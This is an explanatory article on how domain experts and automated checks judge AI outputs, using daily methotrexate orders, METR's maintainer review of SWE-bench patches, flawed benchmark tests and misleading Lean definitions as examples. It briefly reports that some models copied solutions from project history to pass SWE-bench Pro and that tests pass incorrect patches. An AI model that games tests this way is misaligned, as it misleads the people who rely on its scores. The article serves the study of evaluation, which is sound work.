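# Domain expert review of AI outputs: how correctness and acceptability are judged

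## What automated checks can establish and what they leave open

In domain expert review, people with training and practice in a field judge an AI system's outputs in that field. For example, pharmacists review its prescriptions, lawyers review its briefs, and software maintainers review its changes to their code. Experts never see most outputs. A language model can write thousands in an hour, so organisations that use one rely first on automated checks, which are tests of an output that run without a person. An automated check can give a false pass, which means it accepts an output that is wrong or that no competent practitioner would use.

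Well-formedness, correctness and acceptability are separate properties, and a single output, such as a prescription, can have some of them and lack others. An output is well-formed if it has the required form, such as valid syntax, all fields present and values of the right type. It is correct if what it says or does is right for the question or task. It is acceptable if a competent practitioner would let someone use it, given the field's standards, the risks and the person affected.

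### A prescription that passes the format check

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into electronic prescriptions. The pharmacy software needs each prescription as JSON, a common text format for passing data between programs. A schema lists the fields a record must have and the values each field may take. For a patient with arthritis, the model returns this:

```
{"drug": "methotrexate", "dose": 15, "unit": "mg",
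 "frequency": "daily", "indication": "rheumatoid arthritis"}
```

The record passes because it has all five fields, the dose is a number, and "mg" is a permitted unit. "Daily" is also a permitted frequency, since patients take many drugs daily.

A pharmacist would stop the daily methotrexate order at once, because patients with arthritis take the drug once a week and daily dosing can kill them. *Even Low-Dose Methotrexate Can Cause Harm or Death If Taken Daily* (2024), a page for patients from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes an elderly woman whose doctor prescribed 15 mg a week for rheumatoid arthritis. The pharmacy labeled it 15 mg a day, and she followed the label and spent several weeks in hospital with severe toxic effects. In *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, counted 11 reports of serious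 toxicity from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020. It also noted that some cancer treatments do require the drug daily. To see that "daily" is wrong here, a reader has to notice "arthritis" in the next field and know a fact about the drug that isn't in the record.

Changing "daily" to "weekly" makes the dose correct for arthritis, where weekly doses run up to about 25 mg, but the prescription may still be unacceptable. ISMP's page for patients also describes a man with rheumatoid arthritis who was hospitalized with a broken leg. The staff continued his weekly 20 mg dose and gave him diclofenac, a painkiller that makes methotrexate more toxic. His kidneys failed and he died. A pharmacist reviewing a weekly order will therefore want to know what else the patient takes and how well their kidneys work, but the five fields don't include this information.

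The pharmacist's objection to the daily order can become an automated check. In a column for pharmacists, ISMP recommends that ordering software default to "weekly" for oral methotrexate and, ideally, block a daily order until someone has verified a suitable cancer diagnosis. In the imagined hospital, a single rule would reject any record where the drug is methotrexate, the frequency is daily and the indication is not on a list of cancers. The rule catches the record above every time and takes almost no effort to run. This is a small feedback loop, a repeated cycle in which expert judgements change a system or its tests and experts then judge the new outputs. Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, similarly recommend that companies turn every quality problem found while using an AI system into a new test case.

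The rule covers only the error someone foresaw. The weekly order for the man on diclofenac would pass it. So would a daily order with a cancer diagnosis entered by mistake, or a "weekly" dose of 105 mg from a model that had added up seven daily ones. The next drug with an unusual schedule needs its own rule, which somebody has to think of, often after an injury. People can also override a rule. ISMP's column reports a death after a prescriber's office sent an order for 20 mg daily instead of weekly. The pharmacy's software raised a high-dose alert but allowed the pharmacist to bypass it. The risk of such a bypass is the reason for asking for a hard stop. ISMP has listed these safeguards for hospitals since 2014, and PSQH's *Call to Action* reports that their use has been rising since.

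### The kinds of check, ordered by what a pass proves

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that goes back to 1978. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, compare any real oracle D with an imaginary one, G, that always gives the right answer. For a tested behaviour *a*, they define two virtues:

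- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a). Whatever D accepts is right, so there are no false passes.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a). D accepts everything that is right, so it never turns away good work.

An oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and outside trivial cases nobody has the ground truth, G, to compare it with. The definitions also show why people can disagree about a check when they mean different things by "right". A format validator can be sound and complete if "right" means well-formed, but far from sound if it means safe to dispense.

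**Format validation and constrained decoding.** A validator checks the finished output against a schema, while constrained decoding applies the schema as the output is generated. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The decoding software removes the tokens that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest. If the schema permits "daily", "weekly" and "monthly", one of those three words will appear, but the procedure does not favour the correct one.

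In its documentation for *Structured Outputs*, a feature of this kind, OpenAI promises that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a permitted list, except in cases such as a refusal or an answer that hits the length limit. Developers can also set limits on numbers, though a ceiling of 25 mg on the dose would let 15 mg daily through. OpenAI also warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes", and that a model given input unrelated to the schema may make up values to fill the fields.

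*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how often answers that fit a required format also contain the right values. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each field of the answer with a verified value. The sources were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings, all converted to text first. On the encyclopedia passages, one model, GPT-5.4, met the schema in 99.97% of cases but got the whole record right in 48.6%. The highest share of fields that any model got right was 83.0% on the passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. In one meeting the speakers set a product's target age at "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35", an error that would pass schema validation.

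Constrained decoding improved the format of the outputs more than their content. When Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct fields changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's adherence to the schema rose by almost ten points.

These figures call for caution, partly because Singh and colleagues work at a company whose own extraction model is among the 21 tested. They used models from early 2026 or earlier, with reasoning switched off where possible, and newer models may well do better. Their scoring is also strict, since a field counts only if it matches exactly. When they gave partial credit for shared words, the best score on the meetings rose from 23.7% to 46.4%, so some of the "errors" must be correct answers worded differently.

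**Consistency checks** compare one part of an output with another, or with a rule that the whole output must obey. Cook's *Automation and Validation* (2025) gives the example of a transaction whose inputs must equal its outputs, and calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. An output can pass wrongly if its parts agree because they share a mistake. Suppose a model prescribes 15 mg of methotrexate daily when it should be weekly. Each dose is six 2.5 mg tablets, so 28 days of treatment take 168 tablets. If the model writes 168, the output passes, even though daily dosing would endanger the patient. A consistency check would probably have caught the error in the case of the woman whose label wrongly said one dose a day, because her pharmacy gave her a three-month supply of only about 13 doses.

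A certificate provides a stronger check. It is evidence that lets a computer confirm an answer with far less work than it took to find. For example, anyone can check a claimed solution to an equation by substituting it back in and seeing whether the two sides are equal. Passing this check proves the calculation correct, but somebody still has to choose the right equation.

In a reference-answer check, software compares the output with an answer that a person has stored as correct. A pass means that the two match, so its reliability depends on the stored answer and the method of comparison. If the stored answer contains an error, a model that repeats the error gets a false pass. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their encyclopedia records still contained an error after people and a model had reviewed them, and they corrected the ones they found.

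Loose comparison causes false passes too. One common method scores an answer by the words it shares with the stored answer. If the stored answer is "15 mg weekly" and the model writes "15 mg daily", two of the three words match, and the lethal answer scores 0.67 out of 1. Strict comparison can reject correct answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score was 95%.

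A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the tester expects. A pass establishes that the program behaved correctly by the tester's standard on that input, which goes well beyond checking its form. A faulty program can still pass if the fault affects only inputs nobody tried, or if the tester expected the wrong result. Some of the best-known benchmarks use test suites to grade AI-written code. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a code change must make the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed.

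**Formal proof.** A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks every step of a proof, so a proof that passes holds for every case the theorem covers, including cases nobody thought to test. Cook thinks a bug in the core of such a system is very unlikely, and that people are far more likely to have proved the wrong thing. While doing some work for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked at collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee held for two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude, conditions in which aircraft would hardly need the software.

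A **model judge** is a language model instructed to grade outputs in place of a person. Of the checks listed here, it can address the widest range of questions but proves the least. For example, teams can prompt it to assess whether a prescription suits a particular patient, a question of acceptability that schemas and test suites cannot address. But a pass shows only that one model, under one set of instructions, judged the output favourably. The judge may pass a bad output because its instructions are vague, it lacks information about the patient, or it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it grades. Anthropic advises teams to compare such judges closely with human experts before trusting them.

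Gren and Dobslaw argue that models are good at producing code with correct syntax, but that deciding whether an output suits a particular organisation "remains fundamentally a domain expert judgment". A stronger case for expert review holds that automated checks establish only that an output is well formed, and an expert must supply everything else. This is true of format checks, but it is false for certificates and seems doubtful for tests and proofs, which do establish something about what a program does or whether a theorem holds. Like the methotrexate rule, these stronger checks rely on knowledge that a person put in beforehand, by choosing the expected result or writing the statement to prove. Counting cases in each field would show how often people choose badly and whether a model judge can notice when they have.

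### Who counts as an expert, and what they are asked to do

Expertise in one field carries over little to others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by the consultant Hamel Husain on hamel.dev, names a psychologist as the right reviewer for a mental health assistant, a lawyer for software that analyses legal documents and a lead teacher for an educational tool. It warns developers against standing in for these experts. A programmer could confirm that the methotrexate record is valid JSON but would have no reason to question its contents.

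What people learn from a review depends on its form. The simplest form is a pass/fail verdict. hamel.dev prefers this to scores from 1 to 5 because nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, and a team cannot act on the difference. Anthropic's test of a well-designed task also uses pass/fail verdicts, and requires that two domain experts working independently should reach the same one.

A verdict alone doesn't explain the reasons for it, so reviewers often add a written critique. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a flight at the user's request. The reviewer passes the response because the user got what they asked for, but notes in the critique that the assistant should have asked for confirmation first, which the developers would not learn from the verdict.

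Reviewers may instead compare two outputs and choose the better one. People often find this easier than judging one output alone, but it doesn't show whether either output is acceptable. For example, an expert can prefer one of two methotrexate prescriptions because its instructions to the patient are clearer, even though both call for daily doses and neither is safe to dispense.

A rubric is a list of criteria for a task, often with points. It makes the grounds of a judgement explicit and lets several people grade in the same way. However, adding up the points can hide a serious error. If drug, dose, unit, frequency and indication get one point each, a prescription that is lethal because one of them is wrong still scores four out of five. A rubric for prescriptions therefore needs some criteria that fail the whole output if they are not met, and it takes an expert to know which.

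Sign-off before use differs from all of these because the expert is responsible for what happens next to a particular person. ISMP proposes a version for pharmacies in which the sales register locks on every oral methotrexate prescription until a pharmacist steps in to go over the prescription with the patient or a relative.

In any of these forms of review, experts can end up only skimming. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a post by an engineer who helps companies modernise old software, describes experts who received a 2,500-word AI-written account of one module of their own system. They skimmed the first 10 or 20 lines and said it looked good. The engineer's remedy is to give experts the business rules the AI extracted, one at a time, to confirm or correct. The engineer estimates that this takes no longer, and it produces a list of confirmed and corrected rules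 that others can use.

### Measuring agreement

Since nobody has the perfect oracle G, researchers usually judge a grader by how well it agrees with another grader. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. It misleads when most outputs pass. Suppose two pharmacists, A and B, each review the same 100 prescriptions:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
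| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passes | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| A fails | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The reviewers agreed on 92 of the 100 prescriptions, but 91 of those worried no one. They agreed on only one of the nine prescriptions that worried at least one reviewer.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

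p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_c is the rate expected if each grader kept their total numbers of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A and B each pass 95%, so p_c is 0.95 × 0.95 for a shared pass plus 0.05 × 0.05 for a shared fail, or 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the pharmacists had agreed on 46 passes and 46 fails, with the same eight disagreements evenly split, the agreement rate would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84.

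The same arithmetic shows when a model judge is useless. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes a hypothetical lazy judge that passes everything. On these prescriptions, it would agree with pharmacist A on 95 of 100, more often than pharmacist B does, but its kappa would be 0 and it would catch none of the bad prescriptions.

Kappa can also mislead when most cases have the same outcome. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, report on two veterinary eye specialists who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each was fit for breeding. The two agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers rearranged the data to balance passes and fails, keeping the number of agreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High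 Prevalence* describes this as a known paradox of kappa, which appears when one outcome is very common or when one grader strongly favours it. A low kappa may therefore reflect the mix of cases as much as the graders' judgement.

Fixed thresholds are risky for the same reason. Chrome for Developers tells teams to aim for at least 0.61, while Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary and suggest reporting agreement on passes and fails separately. Agreement on passes is twice the number of items both reviewers passed, divided by that doubled number plus the number of items they disagreed on. Agreement on fails is calculated the same way. The two pharmacists' agreement is 96% on passes and 20% on fails, and the low agreement on fails is the concern for a drug like methotrexate.

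## Software patches that pass tests, read by the projects' maintainers

Open-source software projects have long used both automated tests and expert review. Anyone can propose a change to the code, called a patch or, on the hosting site GitHub, a pull request. The project's tests run on it, and then a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads it and decides whether to merge it. Researchers can therefore submit AI-written patches to both the tests and the maintainers and see how often the verdicts differ.

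### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that a developer later resolved. An AI agent, meaning a model that can read and edit files, gets the issue's text and the project's code as it stood before the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how two sets of tests then grade the agent's patch. The tests in the first set came with the human fix, and they fail on the old code but pass on the repaired code. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The agent doesn't see the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

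Many of the original tests were unfair. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required the repaired function to show a warning in the exact words that the library's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't read. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers read each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

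In the screening, OpenAI asked the developers whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid fixes. It did not ask whether the tests would accept bad fixes, though developers could mention this in a free-text field. In test-oracle terms, the screening improved the tests' completeness (accepting valid fixes) much more than their soundness (rejecting bad ones).

### METR's maintainer study

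In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported how many passing patches maintainers would merge. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs software tests. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and a small check supported this assumption, with maintainers approving a failing patch on only one of 27 issues.

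The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the state they were in when the issue arose. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, but acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

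Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that usually run on every proposed change. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also departed from ordinary review by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. This favoured the models, since nobody had prompted them to write proper tests.

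### Measuring the reviewers

A maintainer who rejects half of a model's patches may be finding real faults or may just be strict. To tell which, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They thought most of the others were close, rating the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average and about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Like physicians, maintainers seem to disagree about what counts as good work, though here they disagreed mostly about final details.

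METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate for the model's patches / acceptance rate for merged human patches

Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches that the projects had already merged, so the adjusted rate is a model's acceptance rate divided by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. An adjusted rate of 100% would mean the model did as well as the people who wrote the merged patches. The automated scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

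Dividing the raw acceptance rate by the rate for patches known to be good corrects only for good patches that maintainers reject. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. A raw rate of 34% then means that half the patches were good. But if they also accept 10% of bad patches, the same 34% means that only about 41% were good. A proper measure of how often maintainers accept bad patches would require a set of patches known to be bad. METR's small check on failing patches comes closest, and it suggests that maintainers rarely accept them.

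The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. Allowing for chance alone, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A raw 34% would become 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### How far the maintainers fell below the tests

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. Scores were still about half the automated scores when METR relaxed the standard to count every patch that a maintainer had rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

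METR also converted the results into task length, meaning how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. The benchmark has few long tasks, so these figures are extrapolated and rougher than the percentages.

The gap appeared in all three projects, but its size varied. The table also shows the number of benchmark tasks from each project, as counted by software developer Simon Willison. Standard errors are in brackets.

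| Project | Tasks | Automated score minus maintainers' rate (points) | Difference in yearly improvement (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 44 | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 19 | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Each project had only one or two reviewers, so nobody can tell whether pytest has higher standards or just a stricter reviewer. The sample also leaves out the web framework Django, which by Willison's count supplies 231 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, more than any other project. METR showed that the models' test scores on its 95 issues were close to their scores on the whole benchmark. This suggests the issues were about as difficult as the rest, but Django's maintainers could still be stricter or more lenient than the reviewers in the sample.

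The last column concerns a weaker finding, that the automated score rose about 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' rate across the five models. This would mean the gap was widening, but the standard error is 5.5, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the automated score. METR treats the trend as weak evidence, and five models could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

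### Wrong fixes and unwelcome ones

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. From least to most serious, these were poor code quality, undocumented reasons, damage to other code, and failure to solve the issue.

The two most serious problems are failures of correctness. Either the patch did not fix what the user had reported, or it fixed that but broke something the second set of tests didn't cover. In both cases, the tests passed an incorrect patch. Code quality is a matter of acceptability. The patch may work, but it is verbose, badly styled or at odds with the project's standards, and the maintainers would have to look after it for years.

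The mix of problems in the patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models. Maintainers' taste therefore accounts for only some of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted.

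Code that works can still be unacceptable for a solid engineering reason. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, but sent the remaining lines directly to the program's error output. The function wrote to the same place, so users would see the same text. But if someone later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line would go to the file, and the rest would still go to the error output. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch.

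Patches can also change more than they need to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and found 2,717 units of code change that the fixes did not need. Such edits don't make tests fail, since the program works with or without them. The researchers simulated an automatic clean-up that undid each edit and left it out if the patch's own tests still passed. It removed 70% of the unneeded edits, but more than four in ten of the edits it removed were needed.

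### What the study leaves open, and newer models

METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor would usually get comments and revise, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. METR also ran the models with only one set of supporting software. The lack of continuous integration and the age of the issues made the review less realistic. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and lowered the models' adjusted rates.

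The fixes were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, so the results may not carry over to larger work. An earlier review, METR (2025), used 18 harder tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. It checked for missing tests and documentation as well as faulty code, but it covered only one model, and the reviewers were METR's own staff.

Models have improved a great deal since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the study's co-author Joel Becker expects even large gaps to close fast, with capabilities doubling every three to six months. Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with 2026 models, so the evidence on them is indirect.

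The nearest substitute for having maintainers read each patch is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write down in advance what would make them merge a patch, and software applies their criteria. A patch that fails any of the criteria marked as blockers scores zero, and the other criteria, such as readability, add points. Lu and colleagues test behaviour in the ordinary way, limit which files a patch may touch, and have a model judge style and design. They also run the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where those tests should fail. Before a task goes into use, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Like the rule against daily methotrexate, these criteria turn an expert's objection into a check that anyone can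 rerun, but each task takes more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. On the easier version 1.1, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%. The best models therefore still fall well short of criteria that maintainers wrote. These scores are not acceptance rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on style. The share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score. The results can't show whether the gap METR reported has narrowed, since the tasks are also larger than METR's. Cognition has a commercial interest in the field, and said at the benchmark's launch that it had no plans to publish the tasks.

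In 80% of the new version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, and one automated audit found a security vulnerability. Merged code is a good basis for measuring how strict reviewers are, but it isn't always correct.

Evidence from live projects supports the same conclusion. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents in popular projects, along with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at pull requests meant to make programs faster. Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. But when a reviewer had formally approved the change, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for humans.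 Without approval, projects merged 12% of the agents' changes and 61% of the human ones, so part of the overall difference may reflect who the contributors were rather than what they wrote. Of 30 merged fixes the researchers measured, 18 delivered the promised improvement and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse.

In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the pull requests to one terminal emulator library now involve AI. De Icaza reports that AI fixes improved over the past year from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark", though this is one maintainer's impression of one project. Outside open-source maintenance, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group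 sets for employees.

### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail correct patches. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark, despite the earlier screening. In one task, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three issues because the original human change resolved all three, but the agent receives the description of only one.

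OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions, which helps them pass tests with unstated requirements. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

These flaws weaken METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. If maintainers would have accepted some of those patches, the true gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is smaller than 24 points. METR found only one such issue among 27, but it hadn't chosen the 27 at random. The flaws don't affect METR's other result, that maintainers reject about half of the patches that pass.

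OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks but draws them from project histories in much the same way. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks as well, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 followed:

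- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

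OpenAI put the true figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It describes four kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests | They demand a particular implementation that the instructions don't mention | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified instructions | They omit a requirement that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
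| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading instructions | They point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Patches that follow them fail |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. SWE-bench Pro also gave another kind of false pass. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models copied the solution from the project's history.

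The engineers and the agents found the same broad kinds of flaw, and their categories overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers called tasks broken more often and more often found several flaws in the same task. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (roughly 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (roughly 30). This is the flaw that lets bad patches through. Agents may find it harder to detect because a missing test doesn't produce an error message to investigate, as a test that wrongly rejects a patch does. To notice that a test is missing, a reviewer needs a clear idea of what the feature should do.

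Neither count is a firm estimate for the whole benchmark. The engineers saw only the flagged tasks, so any broken ones among the other 445 went uncounted. The filter drew partly on records of failed attempts and may have missed tasks with tests so lenient that every model passed. The engineers may also have called some sound tasks broken. OpenAI describes no way of measuring how often this happened, such as mixing in tasks known to be sound, as METR did with its 47 human patches. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them or recalculate the models' scores without the tasks judged broken.

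## Computer-checked proofs and the statements mathematicians must read

Unlike a software test, a computer-checked proof covers every case, so the claim that automated checks establish only form is hardest to defend in mathematics. When Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, accepts a proof, the statement in the code follows from the axioms. Mathematicians still have to read that statement to determine whether it is the theorem in the paper.

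### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so definitions, statements and proofs are all code. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate. Any person or program may use any method to search for the proof, because a small program called the kernel checks the result. The standard kernel has about 8,000 lines of code.

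Take the statement that 3 is odd, where a number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k.

1. The author writes the definition of "odd" and the statement "3 is odd". Lean treats the statement as a type, meaning a description of what would count as a proof. Here a proof has to supply a number k and show that 3 = 2k + 1.
2. A person, a search program or an AI model produces a proof term, an object meant to fit that description. In this case it contains the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
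3. The kernel checks that the term fits. It replaces "odd" with its definition, puts 1 in place of k, computes the right-hand side and accepts the term because the two sides are equal.

The proof term for a research theorem may apply thousands of earlier theorems. The kernel checks every application in the same way and rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid.

An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" where a proof should go. Lean records the gap as an extra axiom and can list every axiom a theorem depends on. A complete proof uses at most three standard axioms, the best known of which is the axiom of choice, which lets a mathematician pick an element from any non-empty collection without saying which. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible" infinities is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*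 (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that the two systems match more closely, proving the same statements across a large part of mathematics. A mathematician who trusts this extended set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

These steps do not take the mathematician's intention into account. If the definition of "odd" is wrong, the kernel still checks the proof against it. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk.

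### A definition that makes a theorem trivial

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Whether every perfect number is even has occupied mathematicians for centuries. This code appears to settle it with a one-line proof:

```
import Mathlib

def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℚ, (n : ℚ) = 2 * k

theorem perfect_is_even (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Perfect n) : IsEven n :=
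  ⟨(n : ℚ) / 2, by ring⟩
```

The fault is the symbol ℚ, which lets k be a fraction. Since 7 = 2 × 3.5, the definition makes 7 even, along with every other number. The theorem is therefore true whether or not n is perfect, and the kernel correctly accepts it. A careful reader might spot the ℚ, or notice that the proof never uses the assumption h that n is perfect. Readers can't rely on the names to tell them what has been proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce a Lean proof, warns that anyone can define some complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

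Some statements mislead because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, often gives a function the value 0 where mathematicians would call it undefined. For example, the square root of x has no derivative at x = 0, but Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 there. Freer and Subramanian point out that Mathlib can therefore state the rule for differentiating powers of x without any conditions. The rule is formally valid, but it misleads anyone who assumes that the derivative exists.

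A mistake can also make a statement false. The Xena Project, a blog about Lean run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but every attempt to prove it will fail, and its author will eventually find out why. The mistake in the perfect-number theorem made the proof easier, so its author gets no such warning.

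Freer and Subramanian suggest testing definitions with sanity-check lemmas, small facts that should hold if a definition is right. Trying to prove that 7 is not even would have immediately exposed the problem with ℚ. But as with the methotrexate rule, someone has to think of the check first.

### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

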